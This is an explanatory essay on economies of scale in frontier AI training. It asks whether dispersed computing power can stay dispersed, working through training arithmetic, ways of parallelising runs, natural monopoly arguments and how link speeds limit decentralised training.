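# Economies of scale in frontier AI training, and whether dispersed computing power stays dispersed

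## Training runs, clusters and three kinds of dispersal

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that multiplies and adds them to turn text into a prediction. Training sets the parameters. A frontier training run produces a model that is among the most capable of its time, and it uses a cluster, a group of chips with links fast enough to let them work on one run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest data centres of late 2025 each had the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Only a few companies run data centres that large, but each of these sites held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a great deal of it elsewhere. Whether the rest can matter to the most advanced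 AI depends partly on what the chips in a cluster have to do together.

### One training step

In each training step, the cluster takes a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is a number that measures how bad the predictions were. The chips then work backwards through the model to compute, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The list of these results is called the gradient. The cluster then updates the model by shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step starts from the new values.

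Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, typically trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens a step. DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps by Epoch AI's arithmetic, on batches of 63 million tokens. The number of steps hardly changed while the batch grew 120-fold, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so extra chips can't run the steps in parallel. Thousands of chips can, however, work on the tokens within a batch at once. The fits of Kaplan and colleagues already implied that a thousandfold increase in compute called for about 1.2 times the steps and five times the batch, with most of the rest going into a larger model, though batches later grew much more than those fits implied.

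Suppose eight copies of a model start with identical parameters and share a batch, each on its own chips. Each copy computes the gradient on its eighth of the batch, then the copies average their gradients and each applies the average. Since that average equals the gradient on the whole batch, all eight finish the step with the same parameters that a single enormous chip would have produced, apart from rounding. This exchange is called synchronisation. If the copies skip it, each applies its own gradient and their parameters diverge. At the next step they compute gradients for eight different models, and the average is not the gradient of any one of them. Some methods let the copies diverge for a while before recombining them, with some loss of quality, but ordinary training synchronises them at every step. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that means synchronising 671 billion numbers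 at each of the 235,000 steps.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of a run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware, and the two are easy to confuse.) Kaplan and colleagues gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips need slopes for the parameters and also for the signals that pass between layers. That adds 4. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore

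C ≈ 6ND.

D is the batch size times the number of steps. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained with contributors over the internet, took 6 × 10²² FLOP, given its 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The largest runs of that time, such as xAI's Grok 4 run, used on the order of a thousand times more.

Two features of current models complicate the 6ND rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N has to mean the active ones, as it does in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training. Training a model with 600 billion parameters that sends each token through 40 billion of them takes 6 × 40 billion FLOP per token. Current models also handle long passages, whereas Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation for attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier tokens,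 because their passages were short. Relative to the 2N of the forward pass, the missing term is the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). That is about 5% for 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, but 83% for 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the overall factor of 6 but puts passage length back into the formula. 6ND is still good enough for comparing runs that differ a thousandfold in compute.

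### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge fixed body of text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. In the common scheme that Epoch AI describes, the model writes many answers to the same problem, a scoring procedure ranks them, and the training update makes the higher-ranked answers more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers are only running the model, which is called inference, so they have no gradients to exchange. They need a recent copy of the parameters, which can be two to five steps out of date in the asynchronous version, and they send back text. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run that Prime Intellect spread over many contributors, these machines used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. A large part of reinforcement learning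 can therefore run on scattered hardware in a way that pretraining cannot, although the copies of the model being updated still have to be kept in sync.

The factor of 6 still applies here if the current model generates the answers, because generating a token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes 4N. Asynchronous training repeats the forward pass with fresh parameters, which raises the total to 8N per token. Discarded answers use at least 2N per token for no gain. Generating answers also takes longer than its FLOP count suggests, because the chips have to wait on memory. It uses more chip-hours than the backward pass despite needing half the arithmetic.

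### Four ways to divide the work

The eight copies above are an example of data parallelism, in which every group of chips holds the whole model, processes its own share of the batch, and exchanges gradients with the other groups once per step. This is the obvious way to divide a run between distant sites, because each site can work alone between exchanges.

Engineers can also divide a model by its layers, the successive stages through which a token passes, in what is called pipeline parallelism. One group of chips holds the early layers and passes its results to the group holding the next ones, and the slopes travel back the other way. Each group exchanges data only with its neighbours, and no group needs memory for the whole model. The later groups sit idle until the first results arrive, so engineers feed the batch through in small pieces to shorten the wait.

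Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several chips. A layer consists mostly of multiplications by large grids of numbers, and each chip holds part of a grid. Each chip therefore computes only part of the answer, and the chips must combine their parts before the next operation can begin. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so chips that share a layer normally sit next to one another.

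Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Different chips hold different experts, and each token goes to the chips that hold its experts. This creates heavy, irregular traffic. Large runs usually combine several of these methods, keeping the divisions that require the most communication inside a rack or building and dividing the data between racks or buildings.

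### Location, ownership and control

A run can therefore be spread over several places, at least in principle, without several parties having any say in it. Where a chip is, who owns it and who decides what it computes are separate matters, and people who talk about "decentralised" computing power may mean any of them. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) catalogued more than 500 AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and warned that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are open to customers through the cloud. Valenti, a commentator, describes one campus in the newsletter *The Intelligence Dividend* where a consortium is the landlord, Oracle holds a fifteen-year lease and supplies and owns the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power and decides how to use it.

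Control is the hardest of the three to define because it comes in degrees. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare schemes for sharing the wealth that advanced AI might create, and rank them by how much control each gives citizens over the underlying assets. Shares without votes provide only an income. At the other extreme, they imagine equipment with a "kill switch" that lets each citizen direct, stop or even destroy the part they own. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a test from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared fisheries and irrigation systems. The test is whether most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. When many parties train a model together, this means whether they set the training objective or merely opt in to one that a coordinator has chosen.

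Four simple cases show how far the three can come apart.

| Case | Location | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with ten sites | Dispersed | Concentrated | Concentrated |
| One site with ten owners | Concentrated | Dispersed | Depends on the owners' agreement |
| A thousand owners who all rent to one laboratory | Dispersed | Dispersed | Concentrated while the leases run |
| A thousand owners who pool under rules they set | Dispersed | Dispersed | Dispersed, as votes on joint decisions |

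The largest companies are building something close to the firm with ten sites. Epoch AI describes how they could split a run that needs 10 gigawatts of power into ten blocks of one gigawatt each. The governments that host the sites gain a little leverage, since they can refuse a permit or cut off the electricity. Otherwise the company's head office makes the decisions, as it would with a single site.

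When ten owners share one site, their contract largely determines who controls the computing power. If each owner directs its own tenth of the chips, each controls only a small cluster. To use all the chips for one training run, the owners need a vote, vetoes or an operator they trust, and a badly drafted contract could leave the operator with most of the control.

The thousand owners who rent to one laboratory own the chips but do not choose the jobs. Lin and Zhang (2026) are unusually open about this in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, which proposes a network of privately owned graphics cards for inference. They list four powers that such a network could give its participants: owning the compute, keeping the records, judging whether the work was honest, and releasing the payment. At first, participants would only own the compute. One operator would dispatch the jobs, keep the accounts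 and rule on cheating, and participants would gain the other powers in later stages, if those stages arrive. The owners could still leave, but how much that power matters depends on whether anyone else wants to rent their chips and whether a thousand strangers could leave together.

Pooling under common rules comes nearest to dispersal in all three senses, though how near depends on who sets the rules. EuroHPC, through which European states pool publicly owned supercomputers, has many owners in many places. Garrido-Merchán says its structure is genuinely layered but still some distance from self-government by its users. The researchers who use the machines mostly apply for time, while the states have a say in how the pool is run. He adds that a pool has "redistributed effort without redistributing power" if its members train a model and are then denied access to its parameters.

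Even in a perfectly democratic pool, the training process limits each owner's control. All copies of the model must agree after each synchronisation, so a run has one design and one objective. If a thousand owners train a frontier model together, they cannot each train what they like, and each gets only a vote on a single shared decision. A small owner who loses that vote may have less control over the chips than one who stayed out and ran something modest at home.

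### Why anyone wants the spread

Some writers propose spreading computing power to prevent anyone from monopolising advanced AI. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, fear that states and companies will lose their reason to invest in people once AI does most of the work. Their remedies include training runs spread over many sites, powerful hardware in private hands, and tools that would let more parties run their own clusters. They compare this with the personal computer, and argue that without it computing would have kept helping large organisations consolidate power. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI is harder to enter than social media, where a newcomer such as TikTok could still break in, because nobody can build AI without chips and data centres.

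Drago and Laine accept the objection that spreading AI widely would give some dangerous people access to it. They want heavy investment in defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, in line with the "d/acc" programme of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Epoch AI raises the related problem that many plans for regulating AI assume frontier training stays in a few large, visible places.

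Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a gentler version. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, as TechSpot reported, he wondered about a "universal basic compute" in which "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate. His essay *Three Observations* (2025) returned to the idea of a compute budget for everyone on Earth, out of concern that the balance between capital and labour could go wrong. By April 2026 he was speaking of collective ownership, in *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), from The Most Interesting Thing in AI. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as saying that this ownership "could be in compute or in equities or something else". That August, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported his fear that a handful of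 companies or people would end up in control.

A slice of GPT-7's compute is a right to run someone else's model on their chips. The holder can choose what to ask the model but cannot train a rival to it. Collective ownership of compute would give people more control, and how much more would depend on their voting rights. The right to resell also makes it harder to keep compute dispersed, because people who need money will sell to those who need the most compute.

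Perhaps people could do without control. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled on a large scale without expecting much labour in return, and they see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing. If they are right, a failure to keep computing power dispersed would be less of a disaster than Drago and Laine suppose. But a proposal that relies on dispersal as its safeguard has to show that dispersal will survive ordinary commercial pressure, some of which affects even the owner of a single graphics card. At the prices Lin and Zhang use, the owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens of output. If the card serves one request at a time, it uses 7.8 cents of electricity to produce those tokens, so the owner loses money. Serving many requests together cuts the electricity bill to 1.9 cents or less, but the owner needs someone who can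 gather the requests.

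## Economies of scale and the minimum size of a run

An economy of scale exists when the average cost of a unit of output falls as output grows. The owner of a single graphics card uses one by serving many requests together to cut the electricity bill, and large AI companies do the same with far more hardware. People often confuse this with a second reason to be large, which is that a training run below a certain size may not reach the capability the developer wants, however much the developer would pay per FLOP. The minimum run size for a capability is the size of the smallest run that reaches it at a given date.

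Small holders of chips who face only an economy of scale can still reach the frontier, though at a higher cost. A small bakery likewise pays more per loaf than a bread factory, but it still sells bread, and a subsidy or some loyal customers can cover the difference. If a training run has a minimum size that no small holder can manage alone, they have to pool their chips or give up on reaching the frontier.

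### How many producers a market can hold

AI has two main economies of scale. Chips, power and staff may cost less per FLOP in a large cluster, and a popular model spreads its training cost over more answers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. That is 49 cents per answer over a billion answers, and about half a cent over 100 billion. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds an economy of scope, in which one company can make models for several uses more cheaply than several companies could.

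Most economies of scale run out eventually. Economists call the smallest output at which average cost reaches its lowest level the minimum efficient scale. If that output is a twentieth of what the market buys, about twenty producers can operate at the lowest cost. If it is more than the market buys, one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. This is a natural monopoly, and the formal condition is

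C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b),

where C is the cost of producing a given output, and a and b are any two parts into which the market's output might be split. Costs that meet this condition are "subadditive".

Suppose that training costs F and each answer costs c. One firm can serve the market for F + c(a + b), while two firms with equivalent models pay 2F + c(a + b). One firm is cheaper for any F above zero, however small, so this comparison alone can't tell us how many firms will survive. We also need to know how large F is relative to the market. If customers together pay M more than it costs to answer their questions, at most M/F firms can recover the cost of training. Capacity also matters, as *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates with a ping-pong ball factory that is already making as many balls as it can. If demand grows, a second firm may be able to build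 the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could.

### The smallest cluster for a run

A threshold in FLOP becomes a threshold in chips once the developer decides how long to wait:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation).

Pilz and colleagues' figures for xAI's Colossus cluster imply a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip in the 16-bit number format. If a run achieves 35% of that peak, a share known as utilisation, each H100 does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), each chip contributes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 165,000 chips.

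That run size is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which in mid-2026 was still the largest run on its list. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which gives a second way to calculate the answer. Together, the two estimates imply about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second from each chip, which would require higher utilisation or some arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. The table gives both calculations, along with a run five times larger, which is one year's growth at the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020.

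| Run | Chips for 100 days | Chips for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ per second | 165,000 | 61,000 |
| 246 million H100-hours | 103,000 | 38,000 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ per second | 830,000 | 310,000 |

These numbers are large for one owner but small relative to the world's supply of chips. If a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents held less than 2% of the total in late 2025, that total was above 15 million. In principle, that was enough for about 90 simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size, if the chips were used for nothing else. Supply has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one 165,000-chip cluster every week. A threshold of this size limits producers to those who can use 1% of the world's chips for one job,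 but it doesn't imply a monopoly.

### Why runs much longer than nine months do not pay

An owner below the threshold could train for longer. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take four and a half years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so the owner would do better to start later.

Suppose a developer has a release date in mind, and buys the chips and settles the method on the day the run begins. A longer run allows more time for training but has to begin earlier, with older technology. If the useful training that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years delivers an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL) by the release date, which is greatest when L = 1/g.

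Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. Together these give a yearly gain of 4.05 times, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length for a run is then 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about these trends widens this to a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the effect comes from algorithms. With better hardware alone, the best length would be more than three years.

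For the same hardware budget, a 100-day run delivers about 71% of what a run of the best length does, in less than 40% of the time. An 18-month run delivers about 70% and occupies the chips for more than five times as long as the 100-day run. The calculation probably makes long runs look a little worse than they are, because a developer who can change the method midway or build on an older model loses less by starting early. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of the calculation because it thinks developers can add new chips during a run.

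Developers have been using up this slack. Frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's central estimate is that training times will reach the limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or link more clusters together to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

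### A threshold that moves

In ordinary training, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so there is no amount of compute at which a model suddenly becomes a frontier model. The compute a developer needs depends on what it is trying to match. Over time, the amount needed to reach a fixed capability falls, while the amount needed to reach the frontier rises.

The minimum size of a run that reaches a fixed capability falls over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that needed 165,000 chips for 100 days needs 55,000 a year later and 18,000 the year after. As data centres grow, old runs also take up a smaller share of their capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of the time could do that many in a month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month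 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The minimum size of a frontier training run rises as the leaders train larger models, so a holder of computing power who doesn't add more soon falls far behind. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If that rate continues, a cluster that equals the leader today will have about 1% of the leader's performance in five years.

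A large training run is not enough to reach the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4, despite pretraining on more data than any earlier model, did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements of the other laboratories, which were spending heavily on experiments to find the right recipe before committing to a large run. Counting only the FLOP of the final run therefore understates what it takes to reach the frontier.

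### The argument for reconcentration

The case that dispersed computing power will drift back to a few operators has four premises and a conclusion.

1. At any date, only runs above a minimum size produce the most capable models, and this size keeps rising.
2. Runs of that size need closely linked chips, because the copies of the model have to synchronise at every step.
3. Large firms get the money, electricity and operating skill for such clusters more cheaply than anyone else.
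4. Owners of scattered chips will rent or sell them to the highest bidder, and this will usually be one of the large firms, because an extra chip earns more there than it does alone.
5. So the use of computing power ends with a few operators, however many people owned the chips at first.

Computing power can become concentrated without anyone plotting or cheating, because each small owner accepts a sensible offer and perhaps earns more than they would by using the chips independently. The growth of clusters also makes dispersal harder to maintain over time. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the leading cluster of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts of power. Few owners could match that even if somebody gave them a large cluster now.

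The argument could also hold even if one of its premises failed. If engineers learned to train over slow links, chips might stay in many places, but cheap finance and high bids would still concentrate ownership and control, as when one firm owns ten sites. If the small owners instead refused every offer, they would keep control of clusters too small for a frontier run. Control of frontier training would stay dispersed only if enough of them combined their clusters to exceed the minimum run size, under rules they set and at a cost they were willing to keep paying.

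### Economists and lawyers on natural monopoly

Legal scholars were making a related argument before ChatGPT existed. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argued that training is a large one-time cost while each query costs little, so the average cost per query falls as queries increase. More users also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. He conceded that the fixed costs of software in general are modest compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extended the argument to the whole AI supply chain and found several of its layers highly concentrated.

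In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of all other models. Fourteen months later, in the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and described competition so fierce that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They still worry about M/F, because the rising cost of a leading model reduces the number of producers that a market of a given size can support. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra don't know whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

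They also remember that search engines and social networks went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits. AI lacks the strong network effects of those businesses, since one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins. But a laboratory with better internal models can use them to develop the next generation faster. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, this feedback loop could widen a small lead until nobody can catch up.

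Goldstein and Salib wrote the most direct reply, which starts from the ratio of fixed cost to market size. They assume that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train, that running OpenAI's models costs perhaps $5 billion a year, and that OpenAI's revenue is more than $10 billion. They conclude that training costs are too small to keep rivals out. On these figures, OpenAI's margin alone would pay for about five such runs. But the calculation leaves out much of the fixed cost, because a frontier developer must also keep paying for experiments, researchers and the next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the companies lose money and attribute this mostly to research, development and growth, but research is a fixed cost too. Spending has also grown. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though part of this went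 on serving customers.

Their stronger argument is that fast followers can match a leading model for much less money. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek trained the more capable V3 in late 2024 for just over $5 million. They admit that the smaller figure excludes the research behind V3, but reply that others can now repeat the run for about that price. They argue that the nineteenth-century railways would have made poor monopolies if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, because a competitor could soon have built a second line cheaply. They also cite the scaling laws fitted by Kaplan and colleagues, in which a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by only about 12%. How much that matters depends on the task, and customers may pay a great deal for a small improvement.

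The reply is a stronger argument against a lasting monopoly over any one capability than against the first premise above. Goldstein and Salib accept that only a few firms operate at the frontier, and put the followers about six months behind. That delay hardly matters to a business that wants cheap software, but it could matter a great deal to people who hope that widely held computing power will keep the strongest AI in check, depending on how much the leaders can do in six months.

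Market data fit an oligopoly with changing leaders. In a June 2026 brief, the OECD reported that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price had risen from two to eight in three years, and that models usually stayed in this group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The group can include cheap, modest models, so fewer than eight developers may be at the peak of capability. Competition between developers also doesn't guarantee competition in computing power, because several of them may rent from the same provider. The OECD noted that three companies held 74% of the cloud market in 2023, and Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still considered compute the most significant bottleneck.

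The disagreement is partly about what counts as a natural monopoly. McNish (2026) complains that theorists have defined the term so narrowly that it has become a "unicorn", and proposes a five-part test for when regulators should treat a product as a natural monopoly. If a handful of firms controlled most frontier computing power, that could worry regulators or citizens even if the market did not meet the textbook definition.

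### Grosch's law

Computing has had a strong economy of scale before. In the early 1950s Herb Grosch, who worked at IBM, proposed that a computer's power grows with the square of its price. Under this rule, twice the money bought four times the speed, and a machine a hundred times as fast did each calculation at a tenth of the cost. Cost is then proportional to the square root of power, which makes it subadditive, because √(a + b) is always less than √a + √b. Ten owners who each spent a tenth of the price of a large mainframe would together have had only a tenth of its power.

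Kenneth Knight's analysis of rental prices and performance supported Grosch's law for machines from 1951 to 1963, but his study of machines from 1963 to 1967 did not. It was never certain how much the law reflected the cost of building computers and how much it reflected IBM's pricing. The economy of scale lasted perhaps two decades before mass-produced microprocessors reversed it. By the 1980s, the cheapest arithmetic came from small machines.

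Ownership of computers spread as personal computers reached offices and homes, but much of the work later moved back to central facilities. Companies filled warehouses with the same cheap processors and rented them out as cloud services. One economy of scale had ended, but others remained, such as cheaper power and administration and the ability to keep machines busy by sharing them among many customers.

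AI clusters don't depend on Grosch's kind of economy, because the large firm and the small owner can buy the same H100 and get the same computing power from it. The large firm may get a discount, but its technical advantage comes from linking enough chips to pass the minimum run size. A training method that worked well over slow links could reduce that advantage, as the microprocessor reduced the mainframe's, but it wouldn't make finance, electricity or skilled operators any cheaper for the small owner.

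## Links between chips: why close coupling makes training faster

The case for reconcentration partly assumes that a large training run needs closely linked chips. In ordinary training, an H100 in a garage would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from other chips.

### Link speeds from the rack to the home

The fastest links join chips within a rack. For its current Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 chips, NVIDIA lists a speed of 3 terabytes per second per chip over its NVLink links. That figure counts both directions, so each chip can send about 12,000 gigabits per second (Gbps) while receiving as much. NVIDIA had originally promised 3.6 terabytes per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (in Hungarian). Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that the company had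 quietly edited the specifications.

Between racks, the same chip can send about 1,800 Gbps, roughly a seventh as much. The gap was a little wider in the previous generation. Converge Digest reports 1.8 terabytes per second inside the rack and 800 Gbps between racks at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, a ratio of about nine to one.

Dedicated fibre between data centres carries a great deal of data, but a whole site has to share it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that each pair of fibres has 64 channels of 800 Gbps, or 51,200 Gbps in total. Cisco, which sells network equipment, estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre houses 60,000 to 70,000 chips, each producing up to 800 Gbps of traffic. One fibre pair can therefore carry the full traffic of only 64 such chips. Companies lay fibre in bulk for this reason, and Nokia, another supplier, describes new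 routes with up to 3,456 pairs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in one year, because large training jobs were outgrowing single facilities. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's network joins sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart.

The public internet is far slower. Epoch AI uses figures of 10 Gbps for a business connection and 60 megabits per second (Mbps) for a typical home upload. A chip on NVLink sends data 200,000 times as fast as that home connection.

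### Synchronising 671 billion parameters

Epoch AI illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in roughly 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, one set of gradients is 21.5 trillion bits. To average the gradients, each copy of the model must send nearly twice that, because the chips first add up the gradients and then pass the result back to every copy. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that this factor of two is close to the minimum when many chips take part and the network does none of the adding.

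Each update therefore requires sending about 43 trillion bits. Over a 60 Mbps connection, this takes about 8 days, and 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years. Over a 400 Gbps data-centre port, one update takes 107 seconds and all 235,000 take 292 days. The table extends the calculation to the other links, counting only the time spent sending.

| Link | Speed each way | One update | 235,000 updates |
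|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 0.06 Gbps | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| Business internet | 10 Gbps | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| One data-centre port | 400 Gbps | 107 seconds | 292 days |
| One Rubin chip, between racks | 1,800 Gbps | 24 seconds | 65 days |
| One Rubin chip, inside the rack | 12,000 Gbps | 3.6 seconds | 10 days |
| One fibre pair between sites | 51,200 Gbps | 0.8 seconds | 2 days |

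Even 107 seconds is too slow, because a run that makes 235,000 updates in 100 days has only 37 seconds for each. But if 64 chips in a data centre share one copy of the model, each can synchronise 1/64 of the parameters through its own port, which cuts the exchange to 1.7 seconds. Sixty-four households dividing the work the same way would still need about three hours per update.

### Which division of work needs which link

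Data parallelism works best over a slow link because it needs only one exchange per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for how much traffic each way of dividing the work creates. Suppose a model has 100 layers, represents each token by 12,288 numbers, and expands these to 49,152 and back in every layer, for a total of about 120 billion parameters. If the batch is 4 million tokens and engineers divide the work into eight parts, the formulas give the following totals. The row for experts assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same depth and width, with one expert per token in each layer.

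| Division | Numbers moved per step | When chips exchange data | Link it normally needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layer (pipeline) | 0.7 trillion | Where one group's layers end | Between racks |
| By data | 1.7 trillion | Once per step | Between racks, or fibre between sites |
| By expert | 8.5 trillion | In every layer | Inside the rack |
| Within a layer (tensor) | 138 trillion | After every one or two multiplications | Inside the rack |

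Splitting within a layer moves about 80 times as much data as splitting the batch, and the delays matter just as much. With two multiplications per layer in each direction, 100 layers require 400 exchanges for every piece of the batch. An exchange among eight chips on NVLink takes about 10 microseconds, so 400 take 4 milliseconds. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a one-way trip between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. Four hundred such trips take more than two seconds, and laying more fibre would not reduce that. Splitting the batch between the same two sites adds one round trip of about 11 milliseconds per step.

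Dividing a model by expert moves less data than splitting its layers, but the traffic is harder to plan because any chip may need to send a token to any other. Google engineers Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that a message may need 16 hops to cross a three-dimensional grid of 1,024 chips. For a new chip that mainly serves models, Google adopted a layout that needs at most seven. Models also often send each token to several experts and combine the results, which adds to the traffic. The cloud company Lambda advertises that on a Vera Rubin rack this routing never has to leave NVLink. Fast links can also extend beyond a single rack, as Google uses its own to join 9,600 training chips.

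### Why larger batches are not a way out

If synchronisation is slow, a developer might hope to do it less often by putting more tokens in each batch. This works up to a point. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the direction that would lower the loss on all text, and a larger batch reduces the noise. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

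ΔL = ΔL_max ÷ (1 + B_crit/B).

Here ΔL is the fall in loss from one step, B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and ΔL_max is the fall that an infinitely large batch would produce. At the critical size, a step achieves half the maximum. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so training takes 25% fewer steps but 50% more tokens. A batch ten times the critical size cuts the steps by 45% but multiplies the arithmetic by 5.5, and even an infinitely large batch would only halve the steps.

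The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtle and it takes more tokens to detect them. Bergsma and colleagues (2025), whose work Epoch AI relies on, found that it rises roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. The number of steps is the amount of text divided by the batch size, so it rises with the square root too. A run on a hundred times as much text can use batches ten times as large, but it still needs ten times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, it must synchronise ten times as often, and usually with a larger model. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo avoid such frequent synchronisation only by letting the copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

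### Rack memory and the size of models

Closely linked chips can also work as one large memory. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. At 4 bits per parameter, half of that can hold a model of about 20 trillion parameters, leaving the other half for stored results from conversations in progress. The eight-chip server version has 2 terabytes, according to PCWPlus, so half of its memory can hold about 2 trillion parameters at the same 4 bits each.

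The owner of ten such servers could still run the larger model by putting a tenth of its layers on each, but it would answer slowly. To produce a token, the chips have to read the parameters from memory, and when they serve many requests together they read nearly all the experts. The rack's 72 chips read at the same time, at a combined 1,400 terabytes per second, so they read 10 terabytes of parameters in about 7 milliseconds. Each server reads at 130 terabytes per second, and the servers have to work in sequence, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. The same token takes them about 80 milliseconds. While one server works on a token, the others can process other requests, so total output falls much less than speed, but each user waits about eleven times as long for an answer.

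In reinforcement learning, scattered machines can generate the answers the model trains on, but to do it quickly, each site needs enough closely linked memory to hold the whole model. Thousands of separate eight-chip servers may therefore have plenty of FLOP and still be poorly suited to running the largest models.

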